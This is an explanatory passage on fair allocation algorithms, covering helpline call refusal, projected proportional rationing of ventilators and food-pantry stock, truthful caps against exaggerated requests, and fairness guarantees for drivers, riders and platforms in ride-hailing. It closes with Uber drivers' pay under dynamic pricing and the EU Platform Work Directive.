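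The proof compares whole distributions instead of scores. Shares of 4, 5 and 6 are more equal than 3, 5 and 7 because the poorest recipient has more (4 against 3) and so do the poorest two together (9 against 8), while the totals are the same. Mathematicians call this ordering *majorization*. Some pairs can't be ordered this way. The poorest recipient has more under 2, 4 and 9 than under 1, 7 and 7, but the poorest two together have less (6 against 8). Banerjee and colleagues show that if a platform departs from water-filling, an opponent can choose arrivals that make both the platform's outcome less equal and the planner's more equal. The platform then does worse relative to the planner on any objective of this kind.

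A food bank that plans for the worst case therefore doesn't have to choose between max-min and proportional fairness, since both lead to the same policy. But even the best policy may guarantee very little. Suppose ten charities await ten truckloads of food, and all ten can use the first. Any policy gives some charity at most a tenth of that load, and in the worst case that charity can use none of the others. If one more charity is excluded after each load, a planner who knew the sequence in advance could give each load to the charity about to be excluded, so that every charity got a full load. So no policy can guarantee more than a tenth of the planner's smallest share, and with a hundred charities the limit is a hundredth. A useful max-min guarantee therefore requires some knowledge of future arrivals.

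### Refusing someone while a server is free

Hosseini et al. and Borst and Springer require their algorithms not to waste items, while Ma and Xu's best guarantees depend on refusing customers whom a free server could help. Ma and Xu acknowledge that refusing them breaks the first-come-first-served principle and may seem unfair to them. They add that their algorithms don't address why some groups got worse service to begin with.

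The argument for refusal is that some people have fewer alternatives than others. An English speaker can talk to any of the helpline's 100 volunteers, while a caller who speaks a rare language depends on one. Hospitals keep beds free for emergencies for the same reason, and few people consider that unfair.

Refusing calls is much harder to defend on the helpline. Compared with never refusing, turning away English speakers for the first 27% of the shift serves about 22 fewer of them per shift and one more rare-language caller about every four shifts. This exchange is better under the max-min objective because a type with one caller every hundred shifts has the same weight as a type with 99 callers per shift. Harsanyi's argument for the average favours never refusing, which gives a 95% chance of getting through instead of 73%, and it is persuasive if the calls are routine. The case for refusal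 is much stronger if a missed call could be fatal and English speakers can easily ring another line.

The reason for a refusal also matters. A firm that keeps its last van for wheelchair users can explain that to the rider it turns away. SAMP refuses people because a random draw picked a busy server. On the helpline, it leaves about 37 of the 100 volunteers without a call for the whole shift, and a refused caller could fairly object that most of that idle time benefited nobody.

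Platforms can avoid some of these refusals. On the taxi firm's data, refusing riders made both groups worse off. A platform can check whether it has the same problem by testing a rule that never refuses anyone on its own records. If rare types depend on specialised servers and supply roughly equals demand, Ma and colleagues recommend waiting until all the requests are in before assigning anyone. A helpline could do this by taking callers' phone numbers and calling them back.

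## Rationing one stock among successive claimants

Some suppliers must answer each request before they see the next. The Federal Emergency Management Agency had to do this when US states requested ventilators in spring 2020. New ventilators took months to make, so each one given to an early state left one fewer for later states. A mobile food pantry has the same problem within a day. The van leaves with a fixed load, and the driver learns what each stop needs only on arrival.

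Because this kind of stock is divisible, the supplier decides how much of each claimant's demand to meet rather than whom to refuse. The models below assume that no new stock arrives during allocation. *Sequential Fair Allocation With Replenishments* (2025) drops that assumption.

### Sharing with claimants who may not come

If an agency knew every demand in advance, it could give all claimants the same fill rate, which would be supply divided by total demand. The rule that Manshadi and colleagues propose, *projected proportional allocation*, does the same calculation with a forecast. Each claimant gets a fill rate of

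remaining supply / (current demand + expected future demand),

or 100% if the fraction is above 1. The agency updates its forecast after every request, since a severe outbreak in one state may mean a severe one next door.

Suppose the agency has one truckload and two towns may need it. Three cases are equally likely: neither town needs anything, only the first needs a full truckload, or both do. If the first town asks, there is an even chance that the second will ask too, so expected future demand is 1/2. The first town gets 1/(1 + 1/2) = 2/3 of the truckload, and the second gets the remaining 1/3 if it asks. The table gives the fill rates of the first and second town, counting a town that needs nothing as fully served:

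| | First-come-first-served | Projected proportional allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither town asks | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Only the first asks | 100%, 100% | 67%, 100% |
| Both ask | 100%, 0% | 67%, 33% |
| Average for each town | 100%, 67% | 78%, 78% |
| Average of the lower rate | 67% | 67% |

The two rules tie on ex-post fairness, the average of the lower rate, as does any rule that gives the first town at least half the truckload. They tie because the second town gains as much when both ask as the first loses when it asks alone. On ex-ante fairness, the lower of the two averages, the proportional rule scores 7/9, or 78%, which is the highest score any split can reach. The other rule scores 67%.

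### The limits of any rule

How fair a rule can be depends on the number of claimants and on the *supply scarcity*, which is expected total demand divided by supply. Suppose a hurricane moves along a coast with four towns. It is equally likely to turn out to sea after hitting one, two, three or four, and each town it hits needs 80% of the relief stock. On average it hits 2.5 towns, so the scarcity is 2. If total demand were certain to be twice the supply, every town could have a fill rate of 50%.

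When a town asks, the agency can't tell whether the storm will go further, so the town's allocation is the same either way. The lowest fill rate can't exceed that of the last town hit, which is that town's allocation divided by 0.8. Since the four allocations add up to at most 1, the lowest fill rate averages at most 1/4 × 1/0.8 = 31.25%, or 0.625 of the 50% that certainty would allow. The proportional rule reaches this limit by filling 50%, 37.5%, 25% and 12.5% of the towns' demands, in order.

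Manshadi and colleagues use sequences like this to find the limit for any scarcity μ and any number of claimants n. The ex-post limit is 1 − nμ/(2(n + 1)) when μ is at most 1, and (n + 1)/(2n) once μ reaches (n + 1)/n. The ex-ante limit is 1 − μ/4 when μ is at most 1, and rises to 1 when μ reaches 2. They prove that projected proportional allocation guarantees both limits. The last row of the table is for the best fixed target, a simpler rule.

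| | Scarcity 0.5 | Scarcity 1 | Scarcity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ex post, 2 claimants | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Ex post, 4 claimants | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Ex post, very many claimants | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ex ante, any number | 0.88 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Best fixed target, ex post | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

Each figure is a share of the fill rate that the supply would allow if total demand always equaled its average. At scarcity 2, even a perfect score of 1 means that claimants can expect only half of what they need. A planner who knew every demand in advance would be too strict a benchmark, because no rule can guarantee more than 1/ln(n + 1) of that planner's result, or about 22% with a hundred claimants.

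The proportional rule does well ex ante because, when it rations a claimant, it keeps just enough stock to give expected future demand the same fill rate. In the two-town case, it keeps 1/3 of a truckload for an expected demand of 1/2, so the fill rate is again two-thirds. When it can meet a claimant's demand in full, it keeps at least enough to do the same for expected future demand. Forecasts are right on average, so the expected ratio of outstanding demand to remaining stock never rises from one claimant to the next, and late claimants have no systematic disadvantage. The ex-post proof works backwards from the last claimant and shows that no sequence of unexpected demands can reduce the rule's performance more than the worst cases used to derive the limits.

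A more cautious version never gives a claimant a higher fill rate than the lowest so far. It does at least as well ex post, but it loses the ex-ante guarantee because the last claimant with any demand always gets the lowest rate.

The agency can adopt the proportional rule without first settling on max-min, because the rule's ex-post guarantee also holds for a version of the whole alpha-fairness family that weights claimants by their demand.

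### Fixed targets

An agency could instead choose a *target fill rate*, such as 60%, and meet that share of each claimant's demand until the stock runs out. This rule is easy to explain. An early federal formula in 2020 gave states a fixed percentage of their estimated needs.

A fixed target ignores what each request reveals about later ones. Suppose three towns share one truckload. The first needs almost nothing, but the size of its request shows whether one or both of the other towns will need a full truckload, and the two cases are equally likely. The proportional rule then fills 100% of later requests if one town needs a truckload and 50% if both do, so the lowest fill rate averages 75%. A fixed target of 100% leaves a town with nothing half the time, and a target of 50% never gives any town more than half of what it needs. Either way, the lowest fill rate averages 50%, and no other fixed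 target does better.

When expected demand equals supply, even the best target for a known distribution of demand guarantees only 0.41 in the worst case. The guarantee is this low because a large, uncertain demand can come before a small, certain one. If the large demand exhausts the stock, the last claimant gets nothing, however little they needed.

Fixed targets are much safer when total demand is predictable. The usual measure of predictability is the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation divided by the mean. If a hundred independent claimants each have a standard deviation as large as their mean demand, the coefficient for their total is only 0.1. With expected demand equal to supply, a target of about 78% then guarantees an average lowest fill rate of at least 69%. The proportional rule's guarantee for very many claimants is 50%, and fixed targets have the better guarantee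 as long as the coefficient is below about 0.3. But the 50% guarantee also holds for far more erratic demand, so the comparison doesn't show that the proportional rule would do worse with the same hundred claimants.

### A simulated pandemic and wrong forecasts

Pandemic demand is correlated and unpredictable. Manshadi and colleagues simulated 1,000 outbreaks spreading along a line of four places with equal populations, using a standard epidemic model with parameters based on estimates for COVID-19. They used the peak number of infections in each place as its demand and set supply equal to average total demand. The coefficient of variation was 0.66.

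They compared the proportional rule with the best fixed target and with a *dynamic program*, which works out the best decision for every possible history. They also tested what happened when the agency planned with a faulty epidemic model that put demand about 25% too high or too low. The table shows the average lowest fill rate:

| | Correct model | Demand overestimated | Demand underestimated |
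|---|---|---|---|
| Projected proportional allocation | 78.2% | 77.6% | 77.8% |
| Best fixed target | 54.4% | 46.9% | 54.4% |
| Dynamic program | 78.5% | 78.3% | 74.4% |
| Planner with foresight | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.1% |

The proportional rule did much better than its 60% guarantee and almost as well as the dynamic program. It needs only an average, while the dynamic program needs the full distribution of demands and, when demands are correlated, a number of calculations that grows exponentially with the number of claimants.

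With the correct model, the best fixed target was 100%, which is first-come-first-served. When the agency overestimated demand, it lowered the target to 49% and left 22% of the supply unused although claimants still needed it. When the agency underestimated demand, the dynamic program gave away too much early and sometimes left almost nothing for the last place. The proportional rule's results barely changed, because its decisions respond gradually to the forecast and each new request corrects part of the error.

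This is good evidence that moderate errors do little harm, but it comes from one epidemic model with four places. A forecast that missed a whole later wave would be a different kind of error. If the agency in the two-town case wrongly believed the second town was safe, it would give the first town everything, and ex-ante fairness would fall from 78% to 67%.

### Choosing which stop comes first

A pantry can choose the order of its deliveries, whereas an agency can't choose where an epidemic strikes first. Suppose a van carries one load to two stops. Stop A needs a full load, while stop B is equally likely to need a full load or nothing. If the van visits A first, the driver must decide how much to leave there without knowing B's demand, and no rule can raise the average of the lowest fill rate above 50%. If the van visits B first, the driver can take the whole load to A when B needs nothing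 and give each stop half otherwise, which raises that average to 75%.

Gao, Iravani and Sinclair (2026), in *Sequential Fair Allocation and Routing in Nonprofit Operations*, prove that if the aim is ex-post fairness and the allocation is the best possible, a stop whose demand is known in advance should come last. For the proportional rule, they prove only for some small two-stop cases that the van should start at the stop whose demand has the highest coefficient of variation. In simulations with three to six stops, however, this order combined with the proportional rule came close to the best route and allocation.

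Compared with the proportional rule on the worst route, optimising both the route and the allocation improved the max-min objectives by at most 2%, but narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served stops by up to about 10 percentage points. Optimising only the allocation on the worst route did little to narrow the gap and sometimes widened it.

Gao and colleagues also warn against treating a max-min objective as a measure of equality. As supply rose from 10% to 60% of expected demand, the lowest fill rate went up, but the gap between stops on the same trip widened to 25 points. Rawls's difference principle would allow this, because the worst-served stop gained. A food bank that has promised its partners equal treatment should track the gap separately.

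### Three measures of service

A pantry that returns every week can make up for a bad day, so its partners may judge it by longer-run averages. Ma, MacRury and Stein (2025), in *Forward-backward Contention Resolution Schemes for Fair Rationing*, distinguish three measures:

- *Type I service* is the probability that a claimant gets everything they need. It suits a factory that can't start production with part of an order.
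- *Type II service* is the average amount received divided by average demand. Suppliers that restock the same shops every week often use it.
- *Type III service* is the average of the daily fill rates, which is the measure behind the ex-ante results above.

The choice matters even in the two-town case. The table shows the lower of the two towns' scores if the same situation recurs many times:

| What the first town gets when it asks | Type I | Type II | Type III |
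|---|---|---|---|
| The whole truckload | 67% | 0% | 67% |
| Two-thirds of it | 33% | 33% | 78% |
| Half of it | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| All of it with probability 2/3, otherwise nothing | 78% | 33% | 78% |

Under the proportional rule, both towns have an average fill rate of 78%, but over time the first town gets two-thirds of its total demand and the second only one-third. The second town's average is high mainly because the town counts as fully served whenever it needs nothing. Type II is probably the better measure for a food bank, since days when a town needs no food shouldn't offset days when its people go hungry.

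### Driving the route in reverse

Ma and colleagues look for a guarantee that holds for every stop, using a technique called *contention resolution*. In a simple example, an organiser has a single prize, and a long line of people come forward in a fixed order. Each has a small chance of wanting the prize, and on average one person does. The organiser must give everyone who wants it at least a chance c of getting it.

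Under first-come-first-served, someone at the end of the line gets the prize only 37% of the time. The organiser can raise this chance by turning away some early people at random. But if everyone is guaranteed a chance of c, the prize is gone with probability c by the end of the line. The last person's chance is then at most 1 − c, so c can't exceed 1/2. The organiser achieves 1/2 by at first turning away half of those who want the prize, then gradually fewer.

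Now suppose the line runs in reverse on half the days. In the best scheme, whoever is first has an 87% chance and whoever is last has 38%, so a person at either end averages about 62%. People in the middle have 62% in both directions. Under first come, first served, people at the ends would average 68% and people in the middle 61%, so the organiser still turns a few people away to even out the chances. Ma and colleagues prove that the best possible guarantee is 1/(1 + e^(−1/2)), or about 0.622.

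A pantry using this method first calculates the smallest average amount of food that would give each stop its target level of service. The driver then limits each delivery so that every stop receives at least 62.2% of that amount, averaged over the two directions. Under Type II or Type III service, this gives each stop at least 62.2% of its target. If a planner who knew all demands in advance could give every stop a service level of 80%, the pantry can guarantee each stop just under 50%.

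Visiting the stops in a completely random order would raise the guarantee only slightly, to 0.632, and would usually mean more driving. Reversing the route adds no distance and is easy to explain to the stops at the far end.

Under Type I service, where only a complete delivery counts, reversing helps much less. The guarantee rises from 0.319 to 1/3, and no scheme that alternates direction can guarantee more than 0.422.

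These guarantees assume that the stops' demands are independent, whereas those of Manshadi and colleagues allow any correlation. The 0.622 also can't be compared with their ex-ante figure of 0.75, because it is a share of what the best planner could achieve rather than of what would be possible if demand were certain.

When food is short, the plan may serve a stop only on days when its demand is below a cutoff, because a small request needs less food for the same fill rate. A town could then get nothing on the day its need is greatest, even though its average fill rate meets the guarantee. The guarantee doesn't include a minimum delivery for such days, so a pantry that found this unacceptable would have to add one.

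Alternating the route's direction doesn't improve ex post fairness, because the average over two directions can't be better than the best one. A one-off relief convoy should therefore use the best single order, which often means starting with the least predictable stop. For a weekly pantry, alternating makes more sense because the same communities would otherwise always be last.

### When claimants exaggerate

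Projected proportional allocation rewards exaggeration, as equal fill rates do. If the first town needs one truckload but asks for two, and the forecast for the second town stays the same, the first gets 2/(2 + 1/2) = 0.8 of a truckload instead of 0.67, which leaves the second with 0.2. Fixed targets have the same problem, since a town that expects to get half of what it requests can ask for double.

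Manshadi and colleagues set this problem aside on the grounds that officials can verify demand in a pandemic or natural disaster, and that American law punishes false claims for disaster aid. Events in 2020 cast some doubt on that. *Incentive Compatible Mechanisms for Sequential Fair Resource Allocation with Private Demands* (Salamat, Sinclair and Iravani, 2026) cites a federal audit that reported concerns about states requesting more supplies than they needed. It also describes the charity GetUsPPE, which received over 7,000 requests for protective equipment within three weeks and relied on what the facilities said they needed. A request made early in an outbreak is partly a guess about future patients, which makes dishonesty hard to prove.

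Salamat and colleagues model claimants who want their full demand met and lose something from any surplus, such as storage costs. A simple truthful rule is a cap, which gives everyone what they ask for up to a limit. Nobody gains by exaggerating, since a claimant below the cap already gets enough and one above it can't get more. For two claimants, Salamat and colleagues prove that a cap is the best truthful rule if the loss from a surplus is small enough.

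When a surplus leaves claimants worse off, a menu with a gap can be better than a cap. In one example with a supply of 0.45, the planner offers the first claimant any amount up to 0.071, or exactly 0.176. A claimant who needs little won't take the larger amount because of the surplus it would leave. This menu scores 0.37 on the paper's max-min objective, compared with 0.35 for the best cap.

Simulations with three claimants suggest that ignoring exaggeration greatly lowers scores. Exaggeration lowered the average score by 36 percentage points compared with honest reporting when supply was 40% of expected demand, and by 34 points when it was 60%. The loss was smaller when supplies were very scarce, because the rule limited even large requests, and when supplies were plentiful, because claimants had little to gain by exaggerating. When a surplus did recipients little harm, the best truthful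 rule scored 8 to 12 points higher than the rule that ignored exaggeration, averaged over all levels of supply. These simulations assume that every claimant exaggerates whenever it is to their advantage, so they probably overstate the loss among charities and hospitals that are mostly honest.

A cap also pulls allocations towards equal amounts, much like the rule in *Sequential Fair Allocation of Limited Resources under Stochastic Demands* (2020), which gives each claimant the smaller of their demand and a common threshold. For the two hospitals that shared 55 ventilators earlier, a cap of 45 would meet all of the small hospital's demand but only 45% of the large one's. An agency that can check requests against admission records has good reason to keep the proportional rule, but one that can't may have to accept less equal fill rates to get honest reports.

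## Guarantees for both sides and the platform at once

The food pantry and the helpline had to be fair to one set of people, but every ride-hailing dispatch affects riders, drivers and the company. Suppose a rider wants a 12-kilometre trip. One driver is 1 kilometre away and has earned a lot today, and another is 3 kilometres away and has earned almost nothing. The rider wants the nearer driver, the farther driver needs the fare more, and the company mainly wants somebody to take the trip before the rider cancels.

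### One side at a time

Early algorithms balanced the company's interest against that of one side of the market. *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in On-Demand Ridesourcing* (Lesmana, Zhang and Bei, 2019) does this for drivers. Its method collects requests for a short time, such as 30 seconds, and assigns the whole batch together. Each driver's total includes past earnings and the new trip, and the company sets a floor for these totals. The algorithm starts from the most valuable assignment, then gives any driver below the floor the trip they would have in a max-min assignment. If another driver already had that trip, the displaced driver moves to their own max-min trip, and so on.

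Suppose Ana has earned nothing today and Ben has earned £10. Only Ana can reach a £9 trip, and both can reach a £10 trip. The most valuable assignment gives Ana the £9 trip and Ben the £10 trip, so they end with £9 and £20. The max-min assignment gives Ana the £10 trip and Ben nothing, so both end with £10. The lowest income rises by £1, but total income falls from £29 to £20 and one passenger gets no ride.

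This is close to the worst case. Lesmana and colleagues prove that fairness reduces the total by at most a third, apart from an allowance for differences in pick-up time, and that no algorithm can guarantee a smaller loss. If the company sets the floor at half the best possible minimum, it keeps at least 80% of the total.

In simulations on New York taxi data, the losses were much smaller. In the hardest single batch, the lowest utility of any driver rose more than sixfold, while the total fell by less than 6%. Over two simulated hours with 2,000 taxis, the total hardly changed. But the researchers placed the taxis where there was enough demand and removed the few trips that ended in quiet areas, where a taxi could get stuck. The simulations therefore left out one way that real drivers end up with low incomes.

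A dispatch can also fail because someone refuses it. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (Xu and Xu, 2020) studies riders who cancel after seeing the driver's name and photo. Xu and Xu cite a report that Black drivers for Uber and Lyft earned $13.96 an hour, compared with $16.08 for other drivers. A company that avoids cancellations by sending riders the drivers they prefer will widen such gaps. *Balancing the Tradeoff between Profit and Fairness in Rideshare Platforms During High-Demand Hours* (Nanda, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies busy drivers who turn down riders because of the riders' destination, race or disability.

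In both papers, the company chooses how to divide a total weight of 1 between profit and fairness, where fairness means the lowest rate of successful matches in any group. For each aim, Xu and Xu guarantee a fraction of the best achievable result equal to about 0.46 times the aim's weight, and Nanda and colleagues guarantee 0.37 times the weight. Neither fairness measure includes how much a trip pays.

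### Fairness over a month of driving

Because a driver who does badly today can catch up tomorrow, Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, propose that drivers' total earnings should be proportional to the time they spend available for work. They studied a month of records from a taxi app in a large Asian city, covering 1,462 drivers and 231,268 jobs, where the company always sent the nearest free taxi. The lower-earning half of drivers got 28% of the income, and the bottom tenth made almost nothing. Luck may explain much of this inequality. Bokányi and Hannák (2019), in *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, found in simulations that drivers who perform identically often end up with very different incomes.

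Sühr and colleagues reran the month with other rules, measuring a driver's earnings by the length of each trip minus the distance to the pick-up. When the driver with the lowest total chose first, totals became almost equal. But the drivers' combined earnings fell by 41%, because taxis crossed the city to reach passengers and the total pick-up distance nearly tripled. An equal share of the remaining earnings was about 59% of the old average. The lower-earning half of drivers had already been earning 56% of that average, so the rule helped them very little while greatly reducing the earnings of better-paid drivers.

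A gentler rule, which used an integer program to bring each driver's total closer to the highest total so far, worked better. It lowered inequality by 13% without reducing combined earnings, and it slightly shortened pick-ups. Sühr and colleagues attribute the shorter pick-ups to where drivers happened to end up in this dataset, so the rule might not shorten them in another city.

The same program did badly when it was set to equalise hourly earnings without considering passengers. A £10 trip raises the average hourly earnings of someone who has worked two hours by £5, but those of someone who has worked 200 hours by only 5p. The program therefore kept giving trips to newcomers, and drivers with more than about nine days of active time got close to nothing. Giving passengers' pick-up distances half the weight largely removed this problem, although it reduced hourly inequality by less than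 1%.

### Three plans and a weighted coin

Esmaeili and colleagues give guarantees for drivers, riders and the platform at once. In their model, each driver makes at most one trip and any proposed match may fail. Drivers and riders also have limited *patience*. A rider with a patience of two leaves after two failed matches. The platform knows how often each type of rider arrives and how likely each pairing is to succeed.

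Before the evening begins, the platform solves three benchmark linear programs. Each produces a plan for how often to try matching each driver with each type of rider. Under all three plans, no driver or rider gets, on average, more than one successful match or more attempts than their patience allows. The first plan maximises the platform's profit, the second maximises the average utility of the worst-off group of drivers, and the third maximises the average utility of the worst-off group of riders.

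The company then gives each plan a weight, with the weights adding up to at most 1. When a rider arrives, the platform

1. picks a plan at random according to the weights, or turns the rider away with whatever probability is left over
2. converts the plan's averages for this rider into a definite list of drivers
3. shuffles the list and tries each driver who is still available until a match succeeds.

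The conversion has to respect the rider's patience. Suppose a rider has a patience of two, and the plan is to try driver A 80% of the time, B 70% and C 50%. If the platform drew each driver independently, it would list all three 28% of the time, and the rider might leave before the last attempt. *Dependent rounding* avoids this. The platform can list A and B 50% of the time, A and C 30%, and B and C 20%. Each driver then appears as often as planned, and every list has exactly two names.

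The algorithm guarantees each party its weight divided by 2e, or about 0.18 times its weight. The factor of 2 comes from the shuffled list. A driver misses out if someone earlier on the list accepts, which happens at most half the time. The factor of e comes from drivers leaving during the evening, after either a successful match or too many failures. The proof guarantees only a 30% chance that a given driver is still available halfway through the evening, but averaged over the whole evening, that chance is at least 1/e, or about 37%.

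If matches never fail, the guarantee improves to half of each weight, even when arrival rates change from hour to hour. The platform simulates the evening in advance to estimate how likely each driver is to be free at any time, then skips some of the matches it could make. If a driver has an 80% chance of being free at nine o'clock, the platform makes the planned match 62.5% of the times it could. The match then happens half as often as planned at every hour. This version can also guarantee individual fairness.

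| | Parties covered | Guarantee for each, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Xu | Drivers, company | 0.23 |
| Nanda and colleagues | Riders, company | 0.18 |
| Esmaeili and colleagues, matches may fail | All three | 0.06 |
| Esmaeili and colleagues, matches never fail | All three | 0.17 |

The models differ, so the rows aren't strictly comparable, but a guarantee of 0.06 is weak. If the worst-off group of drivers could average at most £100 an evening, they are guaranteed an average of only £6. Actual results should be much better, because a plan made for one party usually helps the others too, and the proof doesn't account for that benefit.

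### Why the guarantees compete

Even a perfect algorithm couldn't guarantee much to the company, the drivers and the riders all at once. Esmaeili and colleagues prove this with an example of three drivers who can each make one trip, and plenty of riders of three types. For each driver, a trip with one type of rider benefits only the company, a trip with another benefits only the driver, and a trip with the third benefits only the rider. If the platform devotes half the trips to the company's interest, only half are left for drivers and riders together.

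The three competitive ratios therefore can't add up to more than 1 in this market, so no algorithm can guarantee every party more than 1/3. The guarantee of 0.17 when matches never fail is about half that limit. In real markets the conflict is milder, because drivers and riders both want short pick-ups, and drivers and the company both like long trips.

A similar proof shows that group fairness and individual fairness on the same side can conflict almost completely. Suppose two drivers belong to the same group, and there is one trip, worth 1 to the first driver and 100 to the second. The group's average is highest if the second driver always gets the trip. To maximise the lower of the two expected utilities, the platform must give it to the first driver about 99% of the time, and the group then gets about 2% of its best average. As the gap in values grows, the highest possible sum of the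 competitive ratios for the two kinds of fairness approaches 1.

As with the two jobs earlier, the unit of measurement matters. The conflict disappears if the platform measures each driver's result as a share of the best that driver could get, because a coin toss then gives each driver 50% without lowering the group's average.

### The New York experiment

Esmaeili and colleagues tested the algorithm on New York taxi trips from 7 to 8 p.m. on 31 January 2013. Each trial drew 49 drivers and 172 requests from that hour.

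The researchers invented much of the rest. The records don't include demographic information, so they randomly assigned 70% of drivers and riders to an advantaged group and the others to a disadvantaged one. They set the chance of a successful match at 60% between two advantaged people, 30% between two disadvantaged people and 10% for a mixed pair. The company's utility was the length of the trip, the rider's was the negative of the distance to the driver, and the driver's was the trip length minus that distance. They also randomized the drivers' starting positions. The experiment tests the algorithm under assumed discrimination and can't show how New York's taxis treated any real group.

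The comparison was with three greedy rules. One always tried the match with the highest expected profit, and another the match with the highest expected utility for the rider. The rule for drivers found the group with the lowest average so far and tried its best-suited driver first. The table shows competitive ratios:

| Rule | Profit | Driver fairness | Rider fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy for profit | 0.431 | 0.549 | 0.503 |
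| Algorithm, all weight on profit | 0.595 | 0.398 | 0.384 |
| Greedy for drivers | 0.371 | 0.609 | 0.563 |
| Algorithm, all weight on drivers | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.440 |
| Greedy for riders | 0.316 | 0.504 | 0.513 |
| Algorithm, all weight on riders | 0.252 | 0.353 | 0.574 |

All the results are far above the guarantees. The algorithm earns more profit than the greedy rule for profit, but is less fair to riders and drivers. It is fairer to riders than the greedy rule for riders, but earns less profit and is less fair to drivers. The greedy rule for drivers is fairer than the algorithm to both riders and drivers, but earns less profit. That rule is almost as fair to riders as the algorithm is with all its weight on them.

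Esmaeili and colleagues reply that the greedy rule for drivers has no weights to adjust, whereas their algorithm lets the company choose how much weight to give profit, drivers and riders. With half the weight on profit and a quarter on each side, both fairness ratios were around 0.5. Giving drivers no weight lowered their ratio to 0.39, and giving riders no weight lowered theirs to 0.41. This flexibility is useful, but a company could also get it by choosing at random between greedy rules and adjusting the probabilities, although that method would have no guarantee. On this evidence, the main reason to prefer the algorithm is that it protects against markets much worse than the simulated one.

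The ratios also depend on where the scale starts, as merit did with the hotels' star ratings. The researchers defined utility as minus the distance between rider and driver, then added a constant to avoid negative values. If the constant is 4, a driver 3 kilometres away is worth a third as much to the rider as one 1 kilometre away. If it is 10, the farther driver is worth 78% as much.

### Fair waiting times

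*HCRide* (Jiang, Yang and Wang, 2025) measures fairness to riders by waiting time, which they notice more than utility. Riders in the same district and hour should wait about equally long, but waits may differ between districts in proportion to the number of riders for each driver who likes to work there. The system infers drivers' preferences from where they have worked before, and learns by trial and error to keep waits short and fair without sending drivers too often to places they avoid.

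HCRide produced modest gains for every party in tests on data from Shenzhen and New York. Compared with earlier methods, it improved efficiency by about 2%, fairness between riders by 5% to 8%, and the match with drivers' preferences by 8% to 10%.

The definition of fairness between districts is open to question. Suppose the centre and an outer district each have 100 riders an hour, but 50 drivers like working in the centre and only 10 like working in the outer district. A wait five times as long in the outer district then counts as fair, even if drivers avoid the district because of prejudice. *FairVizARD* (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter measure, the lowest share of requests served between any two zones of the city. This would reveal a neglected district whatever the reason for the neglect, but a few routes with hardly any requests could determine the result.

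### What happened to Uber drivers' pay

In all these models, the value of a trip is fixed before the platform decides who gets it. Uber in Britain used to work roughly this way, with fares based on time and distance and the company keeping a fixed share, most recently 25%. In early 2023 it began to introduce dynamic pricing, under which the rider's fare and the driver's pay vary separately from trip to trip.

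Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It*, studied the effects using 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers between 2016 and 2024. The drivers had used their legal right to obtain their own data, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit organisation that represents gig workers. The table shows average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation but before costs such as fuel:

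| | Year before dynamic pricing | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Counting only pick-ups and trips | £37.01 | £35.91 |

Uber's average share of the fare stayed at 25%, but its median share rose to 29%, and it took more than half of some fares. It took larger shares of expensive trips and sometimes lost money on cheap ones. As a result, the amount Uber kept per hour of driving, before its other costs, was 38% higher than it had been from 2020 to early 2022.

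The change also affected drivers unevenly. Of the 114 drivers with records for the whole period, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before, and Binns and colleagues found no clear difference in their hours or experience. The drivers who earned more afterwards accepted slightly more of the jobs they were offered, and Uber's cut of their fares varied less.

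The drivers were volunteers, and those with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to take part. Binns and colleagues also say they can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing, because demand, traffic and the number of drivers changed during the same period. The evidence about how Uber split fares is stronger because it comes from the company's records of each trip.

### The EU's Platform Work Directive

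Drivers in Britain needed data requests and two years of work with researchers to learn how Uber divided their fares. In the European Union, the Platform Work Directive of 2024 is meant to make automated management easier to question. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026), workers must have a right to information about the automated systems that assign work or make decisions about them. They must also be able to get a human review of significant decisions and contest those that affect their working conditions, but these rights don't include a rule for how platforms divide trips.

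A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and member states had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, reported the next day that all but four of the 27 had missed the deadline. Shortly before it, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having met it, while about half of the remaining countries were still debating legislation. The new rights are therefore not yet in force for most of the roughly 43 million people in the EU who work through apps.

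### Can fair matching fix incomes?

Matching determines who gets each trip, but drivers' total income depends largely on other decisions. Suppose 100 drivers serve 400 trips a day at £15 each. They earn an average of £60 a day, so no matching rule can raise the lowest income above £60. If the company recruits another 25 drivers and demand stays the same, this limit falls to £48. If it also cuts pay per trip by 10%, the limit falls to £43.20.

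Better matching can raise the total if riders are going unserved or drivers are travelling too far to reach them, which is most likely at busy times. In the Asian taxi data, only about 20% of the drivers' capacity was in use, so there was little unserved demand. A fairer rule could still have helped the worst-off drivers, but mostly at the expense of other drivers.

The British figures point to the same limit. Hourly pay for pick-ups and trips fell by only 3%, but hourly pay including waiting time fell by 14%, so roughly four-fifths of the 14% fall came from longer waits between jobs. A dispatch algorithm can share out waiting time more evenly, but it can't do much to shorten the average wait if there are too many drivers for the number of riders.

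A company could share money instead of trips. *Data-Driven Methods for Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in Ride-Pooling* (2021) tests a scheme that redistributes part of drivers' earnings after they complete their trips. Under one setting, drivers who doubled the value of their work still earned 80% more on average, so they kept most of the reward for working more. Sharing earnings avoids sending taxis across the city to even out incomes, but it can't make up for low pay rates or too many drivers.

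The company partly controls how many drivers it has. Britain's Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers are working whenever they are logged in and ready to accept a trip, but Binns and colleagues report that Uber still pays only for pick-ups and trips. Extra drivers shorten riders' waits and cost the company almost nothing while they sit idle. If it had to pay for that time, it would have a reason to recruit fewer drivers or find them more work. That would probably raise average hourly pay more than any matching rule, although the company might then turn away some people who want to drive.

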